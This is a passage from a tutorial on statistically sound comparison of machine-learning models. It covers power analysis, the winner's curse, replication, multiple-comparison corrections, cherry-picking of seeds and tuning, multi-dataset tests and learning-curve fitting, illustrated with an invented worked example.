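To find out whether the experiment ever had a chance, they used a model with two levels of variation. A run's score is the method's true average, plus an effect of the seed with variance σ², plus noise from the test examples with variance v. If two methods are exactly equal, the number of runs per method needed to show it is

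n = 2(σ² + v) × (z_threshold + z_half)² / margin².

For 80% power, z_half is 1.282 instead of 0.842, because an unlucky result can now cross the margin on either side, and the chance of this can be at most 10% per side. When all runs share one test set and the claim concerns only that set, the observed variance between runs replaces σ² + v. On one sentiment task, adding binomial noise to the observed variance would have raised the required number of runs from five to 20.

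By this calculation, the original comparison needed 12 runs per method for 80% power. In a simulation matched to its variance, two runs per method established equivalence about 3% of the time. Twelve runs are enough only if the methods are exactly equal. If the true gap were the observed 0.006, the comparison would need about 42.

In the invented case, the formula gives 20 independent runs per model to show equivalence within three points. If A truly led by 2.4 points, the models would still be equivalent by that definition, but showing it would take about 350 runs per model.

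The figure of 12 runs uses a variance estimated from only four runs, and the number actually needed could plausibly be anywhere from four to thousands. Knopov and Shvai therefore suggest doing a pilot of four to six runs per method, using the formula to calculate how many runs are needed, and then doing a fresh set of runs for the final test. They checked this procedure on a public collection of 1,000 small image networks that differ only in their seeds, so the two "methods" were identical. With five pilot runs per method, the procedure established equivalence in 66% of attempts at one margin and 60% at a tighter one, below the intended 80%.

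Two-thirds of the pilots gave too low an estimate of the number of runs needed. A variance estimated from a small sample is more often too low than too high, and most pilots also included none of the few seeds that trained badly. Replacing the pilot variance with the upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval raised the success rates to 80% and 78%, but required about one and a half times as many runs. The same precaution works for detecting differences. In the invented case, it multiplies the variance by 1.74, which raises the number of runs per model from 22 to 38.

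### Why significant results from few runs exaggerate

Low power also distorts significant results. With five independent runs per model and the variances of the invented case, A's measured lead must be at least about 3.9 points to be significant. If its true lead is 2.4 points, most of the significant results will come from experiments in which chance increased A's lead. Anyone who reads only about those results will overestimate A's advantage.

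| Design, with a true lead of 2.4 points | Power | Average lead when significant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 independent runs per model, Welch's test | 29% | 4.6 points |
| 5 shared splits, corrected test | 53% | 3.1 points |
| 22 independent runs per model, Welch's test | 79% | 2.7 points |

If the true lead were one point and each model had five independent runs, the measured leads that reached significance would average 4.1 points.

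Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. The factor by which significant results overstate the true effect is the *exaggeration ratio*, or Type M error, and a significant result in the wrong direction is a Type S error. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) gives an exaggeration ratio of 1.58 at 40% power. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) gives about 2.9 at 13% power, the median power in its sample of medical trials. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes an extreme case from Gelman and Carlin with 6% power, in which significant results are 9.7 times too large on average and 24% of them are in the wrong direction.

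*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows that, in comparisons of language-processing models, both errors grow when the test set is small, the true difference is small, or the two models often disagree about individual examples. At least the first two conditions hold when a new model beats a strong baseline by a point or two on a small benchmark.

The exaggeration can carry over into the next experiment. A researcher who used the reported 4.6-point lead to plan a repeat would calculate that six runs per model were enough. If the true lead is 2.4 points, six runs have only about a one-in-three chance of producing a significant result. The repeat would probably fail, and the failure would look like evidence against A when the problem was too few runs. *The statistical significance filter leads to overconfident expectations of replicability* (2017) warns that a published p-value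 misleads in the same way as the published effect size, because both have been selected for significance.

### Will a significant result replicate?

Berrar asks how likely a significant result is to be significant again, in the same direction, if someone repeats the experiment with the same design and new data from the same population. Replicating a result in this way is harder than getting the same test result from new splits of the same dataset.

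The probability that a repeat of the experiment will also be significant is the experiment's power, which depends on the unknown true difference. Berrar uses the observed difference as the best estimate of it. Under that assumption, if a result is exactly at the significance threshold, about half of the repeats would not be significant. In ten-fold cross-validation with the corrected resampled t-test, a two-tailed p-value of 0.05 gives a replication probability of 52%. To reach 95%, the p-value must be about 0.0028.

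Four simulation studies support these figures, two comparing classifiers over many datasets and two using cross-validation. In one, Berrar compared a support vector machine with a random forest on 1,000 synthetic examples and widened the gap between them by adding features. Only 45% of 1,000 repeats were significant when the average test statistic corresponded to a p-value of 0.050, compared with 96% when it corresponded to 0.0025. Across the four studies, a replication rate near 95% corresponded to an average p-value of 0.0028, so Berrar recommends aiming for about 0.003.

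The estimated chance of replication is very uncertain for any single experiment. The 95% prediction interval around the 52% estimate runs from 5% to almost 100%, and even at a p-value of 0.0028 it runs from 42% to 100%. The simulations also used the average result of 1,000 repeats, which nobody has in practice. Berrar warns that a lucky first experiment will make replication look far too likely. In one simulated set-up where only about half of the repeats were significant, 9% of the experiments had a p-value of 0.0004. Because significant results tend to exaggerate the difference between models, a p-value threshold of 0.003 is probably too lenient to ensure a 95% replication rate.

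There are still good reasons to use a stricter threshold. Repeating a computer experiment often costs less than repeating a clinical trial, and a false claim can waste the time of everyone who builds on it. Benjamin and colleagues proposed 0.005 for new discoveries in 2018, and particle physicists commonly require a p-value of about 3 in 10 million or less.

The main drawback of a stricter threshold is lower power. In the invented case with independent runs, moving from a two-tailed threshold of 0.05 to 0.003 raises the number of runs needed per model from 28 to 52. With five shared splits, A would have to lead by about 7.4 points to pass the stricter threshold, and the test would detect a true lead of 2.4 points less than 5% of the time. If researchers tightened the threshold but kept their experiments small, the few results that passed would exaggerate the true difference even more than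 they do now.

Miller argued in 2009 that one experiment cannot determine its replication probability reliably enough to be worth reporting, and other critics want to abandon significance thresholds. Berrar considers abandoning them unrealistic and presents the replication probability as a supplement to the p-value. A failed repeat is weak evidence against the original finding if the repeat had only a 50% chance of succeeding. A larger repeat would be more informative than a stricter threshold for the first experiment.

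A researcher who can easily train many independent runs can reasonably aim for a p-value of 0.003 and should plan the number of runs to match. With five splits of 1,000 examples, no plausible improvement would reach that target, so it is better to report the interval and treat a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 as a reason to collect more data.

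## Testing many models or datasets, and choosing which results to report

A 5% false positive rate applies to a single test, but few papers make only one comparison. Researchers may compare a new model with several baselines on several datasets, and every extra comparison is another chance of a false positive.

### Correcting for several comparisons

If a researcher runs m independent tests at the 5% level and none of the differences is real, the probability of at least one false positive is

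1 − (1 − 0.05)^m.

If there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive at a threshold of 0.05 is 40% for ten independent tests and 64% for twenty. Williams describes the simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, a p-value must be 0.005 or less to count as significant. The correction is valid even when the tests are not independent, as when several baselines run on the same splits.

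A stricter threshold also makes real differences harder to detect. In the invented example, A must lead B by about 2.5 points to reach a one-tailed p-value of 0.05 in the corrected resampled t-test, and by about 5.3 points to reach 0.005.

*Holm's correction*, from 1979, gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never gives fewer significant differences. The researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. She stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and only the p-values before it count as significant.

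Suppose she had compared A with three more baselines, C, D and E, on the same five splits.

| A against | One-tailed p | Holm threshold | Significant under Holm? | Significant under Bonferroni (0.0125)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.004 | 0.0125 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 0.015 | 0.0167 | Yes | No |
| E | 0.030 | 0.025 | No, stop here | No |
| B | 0.053 | 0.05 | No | No |

Without a correction, A would appear to beat three baselines. Even a p-value of 0.045 for B would not count as significant, because the procedure had already stopped at E.

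Holm's thresholds can be looser than Bonferroni's because only true null hypotheses can produce false positives. Suppose m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first of these, it has rejected at most the m − m₀ false ones, so the threshold is at most 0.05/m₀. By Bonferroni's argument, the chance that any of the m₀ p-values falls below 0.05/m₀ is at most 5%.

Which tests a researcher needs to correct for depends on her claim. If she claims that model A beats all four baselines, she needs all four p-values to be below 0.05, with no correction. If that claim is false, there is at least one baseline that A doesn't beat. The test against that baseline has at most a 5% chance of being significant, so the chance that all four tests are significant is also at most 5%. She does need a correction if she will name whichever baselines A turns out to beat. The correction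 should also cover variants of A that she tried and dropped, and separate tests at each point of a learning curve.

Reporting only the best of many results can mislead in a Bayesian analysis too. Williams prefers Bayesian analysis, citing an argument by Gelman and colleagues that false positives matter less when hardly any two models are exactly equal. But with a non-informative prior, the Bayesian correlated t-test gives a probability of one minus the one-tailed p-value, so picking the highest of ten such probabilities overstates the evidence as much as picking the lowest of ten p-values. Adding a zone of practical equivalence makes the rule for declaring one model better stricter. A hierarchical model, which estimates all the differences together and pulls extreme ones toward the rest, would address the problem more directly, but Williams leaves its use for comparing many algorithms to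 future work.

### Keeping the best seed or split

Even a paper with a single test may report the best of many results. If the researcher published only split 1, A would appear to lead by 5 points instead of 2.4. With differences that vary this much, the split most favourable to A out of five would show it ahead by about 2.4 points on average even if the two models were equally good.

*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) simulated this kind of selection. Differentially private training adds noise to protect the people in the data, which makes scores more variable. The simulation used 500 runs of one image model that differed only in their seeds. Each simulated researcher drew ten runs and presented the best three as a new method, then drew three runs at random as the baseline.

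The two methods were identical, yet the new one came out better in 141 of 1,000 paired t-tests when training was not private, and in 153 to 191 when it was. The paper gives 50 as the number expected without seed picking, but the right figure may be nearer 25, since half of a two-tailed test's false positives would favour the baseline. A common rule of thumb calls the new method better when its mean minus its standard deviation exceeds the baseline's mean plus its standard deviation. This rule did much worse, wrongly favouring the new method 345 to 402 times.

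The t-test's low power with three pairs is the only reason that selecting the best runs didn't produce significant results more often. If the researcher kept the best ten of 33 runs, the test would be significant most of the time.

Roth measured how much picking the best seed raises scores on tabular data. For random forests, reporting the best seed instead of the average raised the AUC by 0.012 with five seeds, 0.016 with ten and 0.026 with 100. Logistic regression gained nothing, because its result does not depend on the seed. In another of Roth's experiments, the gain from the best of ten seeds was 0.045, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The gain was much smaller with more data, falling from 0.056 with 1,000 examples to 0.005 with 10,000 on a smaller group of datasets.

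Researchers can select favourable results without intending to. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports a gap of about 0.5 points between the best and worst seeds on ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, and notes that researchers commonly treat a gain of that size as significant. It argues that researchers select lucky seeds whenever they change their code, rerun it and keep the version that scored higher, and that reviewers select again by favouring high scores. This is plausible, but the paper did not measure how often it happens.

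The change measured with a single seed can even have the wrong sign. *Phantom Gains* (2026) audits methods for training language models on their own output. In it, a majority-vote method gained 4.0 points of accuracy with one seed and lost 2.8 and 1.0 points with two others. The difference was not due to the test problems, since on the same 175 problems, the model from the first seed learned to solve 20 and lost the ability to solve 11, while the model from the second learned 19 and lost 29.

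### Adding trials until the result is significant

The corrected one-tailed p-value in the invented case is 0.053, so the researcher may be tempted to run a sixth split. If A led by one point on that split, less than its average lead so far, the p-value would fall to 0.044. If A didn't lead, she could run a seventh split.

This is *optional stopping*, and it raises the false positive rate because she stops at a favourable moment but carries on after an unfavourable one. For independent, normally distributed differences with a known standard deviation, a two-tailed test at the 5% level has these false positive rates when the researcher tests at equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result:

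| Number of times she tests | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% |

A researcher who keeps adding independent runs and retesting is certain to reach significance eventually if she has no limit on runs, even when the models perform equally well. If she instead adds random splits of one dataset, the corrected statistic stabilizes as the number of splits grows, so her false-positive rate stays below 100% but still exceeds 5%.

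Adding trials is fine if the decision to add them doesn't depend on which model is ahead, as in the earlier protocol. If she wants to test the results along the way, she can fix the number of tests in advance and divide the significance threshold by that number. With five tests and an overall threshold of 0.05, she would use 0.01 each time.

### Tuning the new model longer

Unequal tuning is harder to detect because it produces a real difference, and adding splits makes that difference more significant. The researcher can't determine from the test whether the method or the tuning caused it.

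Shehzad and Jannach (2023), in *Everyone's a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models*, tuned seven neural recommendation models on three datasets and compared them with untuned versions. On every dataset, the worst tuned model beat the best untuned one, so researchers could have presented any of the seven as the new state of the art by tuning only that one. The untuned models used arbitrarily chosen settings, which may be worse than a careful author's defaults. However, only two of the 21 conference papers from 2022 that Shehzad and Jannach read fully documented the tuning of all models. A simple linear model with one main setting would have beaten all seven tuned networks on all three datasets, so the choice of baselines can mislead as much as their tuning.

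In *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, Luo, Shi and Wu (2024) lightly tuned three older kinds of graph neural network. These matched or beat recent, more elaborate models on 17 of 18 datasets.

The effect is also large in language-model training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. Many papers had claimed that a new optimizer was 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. Tuning only the learning rate of a widely used AdamW baseline made it up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the speedup shrank to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

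A fair comparison requires tuning each method separately rather than giving them all the same settings. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, was about 0.6 for one optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW. Even careful tuning doesn't settle every ranking. Different optimizers came first in a benchmark that Semenov and colleagues ran at about the same time. Wen and colleagues attribute this largely to smaller batches of training data and partly to differences in tuning.

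*Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) sets a good example. It gave every optimizer the same number of tuning runs on each task (100 on two tasks and 50 on two others), then retrained each winning configuration in full with three new seeds. It reports the whole search budget, and it scored each run at the end of training, not at its best point.

### Choosing by test score or by metric

In Roth's experiments, choosing the configuration with the best test score raised the AUC by 0.022 with five candidates and 0.040 with ten, and the rise levelled off at 0.044 with 19. Selecting by test score can therefore inflate the result even when a researcher tries only a handful of variants.

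Researchers can also choose which metric to report. In Roth's data, changing the metric reversed the ranking of models on 31% of datasets. Someone who calculates accuracy, AUC and several other scores, then features the one on which A wins, has picked that result from several comparisons.

### Several datasets are not extra trials

Suppose the researcher also runs A and B on three other datasets, with five splits of each. A's mean leads on the four datasets are 2.4, 5.0, −1.0 and 0.4 points, and the differences vary between splits as much as before. If she pools all 20 differences in one paired t-test, the mean lead is 1.7 points, t is 2.54 and the one-tailed p-value is 0.010.

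That p-value is wrong if she wants to claim that A is better on datasets of this kind. Five splits of one dataset give five measurements of A's lead on that dataset, but only one observation of how the lead varies between datasets. In Williams's terms, the dataset is the random factor, because she has sampled datasets and wants to generalise over them. A t-test on the four datasets' mean leads gives t = 1.31 with three degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.14. Running 100 splits per dataset would make the pooled p-value tiny, but she would learn nothing from it about a fifth dataset.

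Pooling is also flawed when the datasets' scales differ. A five-point gain may be routine on one dataset and unusually large on another, so the dataset with the widest spread can dominate the average.

Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* avoids both problems by counting each dataset once and replacing scores with ranks. For two models, it recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test on one difference per dataset. For more than two, it recommends the following procedure.

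1. Average each model's scores on each dataset, then rank the models within the dataset, with 1 for the best.
2. Average each model's ranks over the datasets.
3. Use the *Friedman test* to check whether the average ranks differ more than chance would explain. With N datasets, k models and average ranks R, the statistic is 12N / (k(k + 1)) × (ΣR² − k(k + 1)²/4), which approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.
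4. If it is significant, compare pairs of models.

If models A, B and C have average ranks of 1.3, 2.2 and 2.5 on ten datasets, the Friedman statistic is 7.8 and the p-value is 0.02. The *Nemenyi test*, which compares every pair, requires a gap of 1.05 in average rank for significance, so A is significantly better than C but not significantly better than B.

If the researcher only wants to compare A with the other two, she can divide each gap by its standard error, √(k(k + 1)/(6N)) = 0.447. This gives two-tailed p-values of 0.007 for C and 0.044 for B, and both remain significant after Holm's correction for two tests. She gains power by not comparing B with C. For comparing every pair, García and Herrera (2008) proposed more powerful procedures than Demšar's.

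Ranks discard the size of each win and how certain it is. Williams gives an example of two models recognising natural switching between languages, tested on 11 language pairs. A graph network was more accurate on four pairs and a language model on seven. The Friedman p-value of 0.37 depends only on that four-to-seven count, although some wins were so narrow that new test examples could reverse them.

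Testing each language pair separately with McNemar's test gave two p-values below 0.05. The graph network won on Danish–English (0.045) and the language model on Turkish–English (0.00067). With 11 tests, Holm's thresholds for the two smallest p-values are 0.0045 and 0.005, so only the Turkish–English result remains significant. Williams's Bayesian version of the test, which includes a zone of practical equivalence, picks out the same pair. A hierarchical model of all 11 pairs gives a 74% probability that the two models would be practically equivalent on a new language pair. Such a model uses more of the data than ranks do, but it requires scores that are comparable across datasets.

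Demšar's procedure also needs a reasonable number of datasets. With four, the one-tailed Wilcoxon p-value is 0.0625 even if A wins on all of them. The result also depends on which other models are included, because adding a third model that falls between two others on some datasets can change the gap between their average ranks.

### How sturdy are state-of-the-art claims?

In 2025, between 20% and 41% of accepted papers at six major AI conferences used the phrase "state of the art" or a variant in their abstracts. Oh (2026), in *Position*, who counted them, argues that readers take the phrase to mean more than a higher average. Oh tested this on ten public leaderboards covering language, vision, speech, video, tabular data and time series. For each pair of leading models (usually the top 20), Oh applied three checks to the one with the better average:

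- *Effect size.* The mean lead must exceed 0.2 standard deviations of the differences across datasets.
- *Win rate.* The model must win on more than 60% of the datasets.
- *Removal.* Reversing the ranking must require removing more than 20% of the datasets, starting with those that favour the winner most.

On individual leaderboards, between 39% and 75% of pairs failed at least one check, and 52% of all 1,702 pairs did. Failures were most common among pairs near the top. On HELM MMLU, a 57-subject test of language models, 53% of pairs among the top ten failed, compared with 20% among the top 60.

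The thresholds could be called arbitrary, but Oh replies that they are lenient and that the required win rate is well below the 75% set by Bouthillier and colleagues. Lowering the required win rate to 50% reduces the overall failure rate only from 52% to 49%. Oh also writes that the failure rate stays above 50% on all ten leaderboards under the most lenient settings, but the paper's figures contradict this. With the lower win rate, the failure rate ranges from 35% to 75% and is below 50% on five leaderboards.

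Relaxing the win-rate requirement is a weak test of the objection, because the removal check is the strictest of the three. If the differences are normally distributed across many datasets, a win rate above 60% requires a mean lead of 0.25 standard deviations, while passing the removal check requires 0.35. Any pair that passes the removal check therefore passes the other two. Removing the best fifth of a model's results is a severe test, and a reader who considers it unreasonable will not be persuaded by the 52%.

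The fixed thresholds also don't change with the number of datasets. A lead of 0.35 standard deviations is 2.6 standard errors with 57 subjects but only one standard error with eight datasets. On the eight-dataset speech-recognition leaderboard, 54% of pairs passed all three checks, but only 9% differed significantly in a Wilcoxon test. On HELM MMLU, 61% passed and 75% differed significantly. The two time-series leaderboards instead overstate the number of datasets, because they count four forecasting horizons of each of 18 datasets as 72 separate units.

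The exact percentage therefore means little, but the checks are still useful for a single comparison. They are easy to calculate, and reporting that "A has the highest average but wins on only four of nine datasets" gives readers information that the average alone does not. Oh recommends matching the wording to the evidence, for example by writing "lowest average error on this benchmark" instead of "state of the art".

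### What to write down and what to disclose

A dated plan lets readers distinguish a prediction from a choice made after seeing the results. The plan doesn't need to be in a formal registry. Roth recorded predictions for 13 experiments before collecting the data, and ten held up. One failed prediction was that the gain from picking seeds would persist on large datasets.

| | Write down before the first run | Disclose afterwards |
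|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The models, datasets and main metric behind the claim; the test, its direction and any correction | Every comparison made, including dropped variants, datasets and metrics |
| Trials | The number of splits and seeds, or the rule for adding more | How many runs finished, failed or came later than planned |
| Tuning | The search space and number of configurations for each model | The full budget spent on each model, including early manual trials |
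| Test parts | When to score them, and for which models | How often anyone looked at a test score before the final one |
| Claim | The smallest lead that would matter | The result for each dataset, and every departure from the plan |

For the invented case, the disclosure could be as short as this:

> We planned five splits and one comparison, A against B, on accuracy. On each split we tried 30 configurations of each model and chose among them using the validation part. We scored each test part once per model and excluded no runs. We had earlier tried two other versions of A on the validation parts and dropped both.

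## Learning curves over training-set fractions

The five splits in the invented case compare A and B with 800 training examples, so the researcher can't tell from them which model would be better with 200 examples or with 5,000. For that she needs a *learning curve*, which plots test performance against the number of training examples. (Many papers use the same name for a plot of performance against training time.) *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) points out that two practical questions depend on where this curve levels off: whether more labels would help, and how much of a large dataset is worth training on.

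### Building the curve

The researcher can build the curve on the splits she already has.

1. On each split, set the 100 test examples aside and use the same ones for every point.
2. Shuffle the 800 training examples once, keeping the class shares roughly constant, and take the first 100, 200, 400 and 800.
3. At each size, fit all preprocessing on that subset alone and tune both models afresh with equal budgets.
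4. Score each final model once on the split's test part.
5. Repeat this on every split, with both models on the same subsets.
6. Plot the mean score at each size against the number of examples, give the fractions too, and name the error bars.

If the test part stays fixed within a split, its difficulty affects every training-set size alike. Hard test examples lower the whole curve for that split, but the change from 200 to 400 training examples is still informative. The test part still has to change between splits, because repeating the experiment on a single test part cannot average out the luck of which examples it contains.

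Doubling the training-set size each time suits the usual shape of a learning curve, where each extra example helps less than the one before. Equal steps of 200 would put only one point in the steep early part. If training time is proportional to the number of examples, training on 100, 200 and 400 examples also takes less time in total than training on the full 800. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, suggest that a minimal curve may need only four models, trained on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the data. But one of their main datasets had 10,000 held-out images for scoring, and with only 100 test examples, a curve from one split is far too noisy.

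The subsets are *nested*, so each one contains all the smaller ones. For example, the 200-example subset includes the first 100 examples. This imitates a project that keeps collecting data, and it removes some noise from the change between sizes. Nesting also makes the points on a curve dependent, because they share training examples as well as a test part. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence that the noise is small, since the same chance effects may have shifted every point in the same direction. Similarly, if A leads at three neighbouring sizes, this is much weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

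In *SPARC*, a study of machine learning for materials discovery, Feng, Han and colleagues (2026) allowed for the dependence between points from the same split by resampling complete curves. They ran 20 random splits with nested subsets on each of two small datasets. To calculate an interval, they repeatedly drew 20 curves with replacement, keeping the points from each split together. Resampling each training-set size separately would have lost the dependence between those points. They note that their intervals describe variation between splits of one dataset, not variation between datasets.

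Retuning matters because the best settings often depend on the amount of data. A network that needs little regularisation with 800 examples may need much more with 100. If the researcher tunes only at 800 and reuses the settings, the left side of the curve will partly reflect how poorly those settings suit small datasets. If this affects one model more than the other, it alone may make the curves cross.

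Preprocessing also has to be fitted on the training subset alone. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, a large database of learning curves, compared curves with preprocessing fitted on the subset and on the whole dataset. With features rescaled to a fixed range, 12.3% of the curves differed significantly at one or more training-set sizes. Roth found that fitting on the whole dataset was nearly harmless in ordinary cross-validation, but a subset of 100 examples gives a much rougher estimate of a feature's range than a full training set. Yan and colleagues consider fitting on the whole dataset acceptable for choosing among models when all the data are already available, but it is wrong for estimating how much data a new project would need.

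If the validation set stays at 100 examples while the training set shrinks, a model with 100 training examples requires 200 labels in total. In a paper about saving labels, researchers should either count both sets or shrink the validation set along with the training set.

The researcher can use the corrected 95% interval at each size for the error bars. The correction factor stays the same along the curve because it depends on how many examples two test parts share, which is still a tenth of each part when the model trains on only 100 examples. Entering 100/100 as the test-to-training ratio would nearly double the standard error. Since the question is which model is better, a second panel showing A's lead at each size, with its own interval, is more useful than two sets of overlapping bars. Thin lines for the individual splits are also worth adding. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021)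 warns that an average can hide the shape of the individual curves, and a run that suddenly fails or improves is easy to miss in a mean.

### A 20-split example

Partin, Brettin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer Cell Lines*, used almost this design to ask whether more laboratory data would improve predictions of how cancer cells respond to drugs. They took four datasets, each with between about 98,000 and 750,000 measured responses, and split each one 20 times into 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test data. Within each split, they drew nested training subsets, usually ten, and kept the validation and test sets fixed. This took 200 training runs for most combinations of model and dataset.

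No model had the lowest error on every dataset at every training-set size. On two of the four datasets, tuned boosted decision trees had the lowest error at the smaller sizes, but both neural networks overtook them as the training set grew. A comparison at only one size would not have shown that the ranking on these two datasets depended on the amount of training data.

The study departs from the procedure above in two ways that affect this result. Partin and colleagues tuned each model once per dataset, training on 80% of the data, and reused the settings at every size, so the networks' settings may have suited small subsets badly, although early stopping did adapt the length of training. The search also used the whole dataset, including examples that later appeared in test parts. They also plotted the median over splits, which is reasonable for fitting a smooth curve because it is less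 sensitive than the mean to an occasional failed run, but it hides failures that someone choosing a model may want to know about.

The random splits put the same cell lines and drugs in both the training and held-out data, so the curves show how well the models predict new combinations of cell lines and drugs that also appear in the training data. A curve for new drugs could look quite different.

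### Reading a gap in two directions

Suppose that the true error rates in the invented case are

error of A = 0.10 + 1.98/√n and error of B = 0.16 + 0.96/√n,

where n is the number of training examples. With unlimited data, A would reach 90% accuracy and B 84%, but A needs more data to get close to its limit. At 800 examples, the formulas give the means from the five splits.

| Training examples | Fraction | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | A's lead (points) |
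|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5% | 70.2% | 74.4% | −4.2 |
| 200 | 25% | 76.0% | 77.2% | −1.2 |
| 400 | 50% | 80.1% | 79.2% | 0.9 |
| 800 | 100% | 83.0% | 80.6% | 2.4 |

The curves cross at 289 examples, where 1.02/√n equals 0.06. B is the better choice with 150 labelled examples, and A is better with 800.

The vertical gap between the curves is the difference in accuracy at a fixed training-set size. At 800 examples, A is 2.4 points more accurate than B. The horizontal gap is the number of labels saved at a fixed accuracy. A reaches B's 80.6% with about 444 examples, 356 fewer than B needs. This may be the more useful figure if labels are expensive. Hoiem and colleagues used a horizontal comparison to show that, on a dataset of scene photographs, training on randomly altered copies of the images lowered the error about as much as collecting 1.8 times as many images would have.

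The saving in labels depends on the target accuracy. B would need about 9,200 examples to match A's 83.0%, while A would need 161 to match the 74.4% that B reaches with 100. A needs 44% fewer labels than B only at the accuracy that B reaches with 800 examples.

A horizontal gap is also less certain than it looks, because a small error in the height of a flat curve greatly changes the number of examples needed to reach a given score. The corrected 95% interval for A's lead at 800 examples runs from −0.8 to 5.6 points. If A's curve has the assumed shape and only its height is uncertain, A needs between about 250 and 1,020 examples to match B. The data are therefore compatible both with A needing less than a third of B's labels and with A needing more labels than B.

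### Fitting a power law

To describe the whole curve, or to predict beyond its last point, researchers usually fit a *power law*:

error(n) = a + b × n^(−c).

Here, a is the error that would remain with unlimited data, b sets how much the error can fall, and c sets how fast it falls. Both invented curves have c = 0.5. Partin and colleagues fitted this formula by least squares, giving more weight to larger training sets. They left out the smallest sizes, where the models did little better than guessing and the formula does not apply.

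Three points at doubling sizes are enough to calculate all three values by hand, which shows why the result is fragile. A's error falls by 5.8 points from 100 to 200 examples and by 4.1 points from 200 to 400, so the second drop is 0.71 times the first. If each further doubling shrinks the drop by the same ratio, the remaining drops total 4.1 × (0.71 + 0.71² + …) = 9.9 points. Subtracting this from the 19.9% error at 400 examples gives the expected limit of 10%.

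Now suppose that the measured error at 400 examples is wrong by one point.

| Measured error at 400 | Ratio of successive drops | Predicted accuracy at 800 | Predicted accuracy with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.9% | 0.88 | 85.6% | 118% |
| 19.9% (correct) | 0.71 | 83.0% | 90% |
| 20.9% | 0.53 | 80.8% | 83% |

An error of one point is quite possible with five splits, because the standard error of the difference between A and B is 1.16 points. Noise that moves all three points on the curve together matters much less, which is another reason to keep the test set fixed and nest the training subsets.

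Real fits have the same weakness. Hoiem and colleagues repeatedly fitted curves to four resampled points and found that the estimated limit varied widely, while the estimated error near the largest size was stable. For one network, the full formula gave an impossible error limit of −5.6%, while fixing c at 0.5 and using only the three largest sizes gave 9.1%. The two fits agreed much better on the error at the largest size, 20.5% and 18.8%. Feng and colleagues fitted a related curve to a dataset of 99 polymers, using R², the share of the variation that a model explains. The fitted ceiling was 0.22, with a 90% interval from 0.15 to 0.56.

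Hoiem and colleagues therefore recommend reporting two numbers that are more stable: the fitted error at the full training size and the *data reliance*, which measures how steeply the error is changing there. When c is 0.5, the data reliance is b divided by the square root of the training size, or 7.0 points for A and 3.4 for B at 800 examples. Quadrupling the training data should then lower the error by half the data reliance, or 3.5 points for A and 1.7 for B.

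Short extrapolations can work well when the points on the curve are precise. On a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, Hoiem and colleagues used models trained on 200 or fewer images per class to predict the error at 400. The predictions were typically off by 0.85 percentage points. They treat four times the largest training size used in the fit as the limit of accurate extrapolation.

Papers disagree about the reliability of much longer extrapolations. *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* (2025), a study of chest X-rays, found a strong correlation between the slope of the fitted curve at about 50 examples and the final plateau, and concluded that small subsets reliably predict performance at larger scales. However, even with a strong correlation across tasks, the predicted plateau for any one task can be several points off. *Sample Size Calculations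 for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) describes the accuracy of extrapolation from pilot data as variable.

A power law that closely fits a learning curve may still predict poorly at larger training sizes. The power laws of Partin and colleagues had an R² above 0.99, which shows only that the curves passed near the points used to fit them. From these fits, they calculated that tuned trees would need 18.9 times as much data on the largest dataset, or 12.8 million measurements, to cut their error by a tenth. The fit contains no evidence about what happens at that size. A better check is to leave out the largest training size, predict the result there from the smaller sizes, and report how far off the prediction was. In the invented case, this means predicting the accuracy at 800 examples from the first three points.

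### Curves that get worse with more data

Under a power law, more data always help, and each doubling helps less than the last. Some dips in a measured curve are real, but small ones are usually noise. In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026), two of the scores fell slightly when the labelled share rose from 20% to 40%, but by no more than they varied between seeds.

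To count them, Yan and colleagues trained 28 learning methods, mostly classical ones, on 265 tabular datasets. The nested training sets started at 16 examples and grew by about 9% at each step, so their sizes were spaced four times as densely as in an earlier version of the database. Each curve averages 25 repeats, using five test sets and, for each test set, five validation sets. The project took 600,000 hours of processor time.

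One test for whether a learning curve gets worse with more data uses the pair of training-set sizes with the largest rise in mean error from the smaller to the larger. A one-sided paired t-test compares the 25 errors at each of those two sizes. Picking the worst pair amounts to testing every pair, so a Bonferroni correction is applied. A dataset of 1,000 examples would have about 46 sizes and 1,035 pairs, so the p-value would have to be below 0.00005. A similar test on three sizes looks for places where the curve bulges above a straight line, which means later data helped more than earlier data.

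On 72 carefully chosen datasets without feature scaling, 11.1% of the curves got significantly worse at some point and 10.3% bulged. In all, 14.3% of the curves failed at least one test, compared with 8.1% in the older, coarser database. Standardising the features lowered the 14.3% only to 11.2%. The differences between learning methods were much larger, as these figures for all 265 datasets show.

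| Learning method | Ill-behaved, no scaling | Ill-behaved, standardised features |
|---|---|---|
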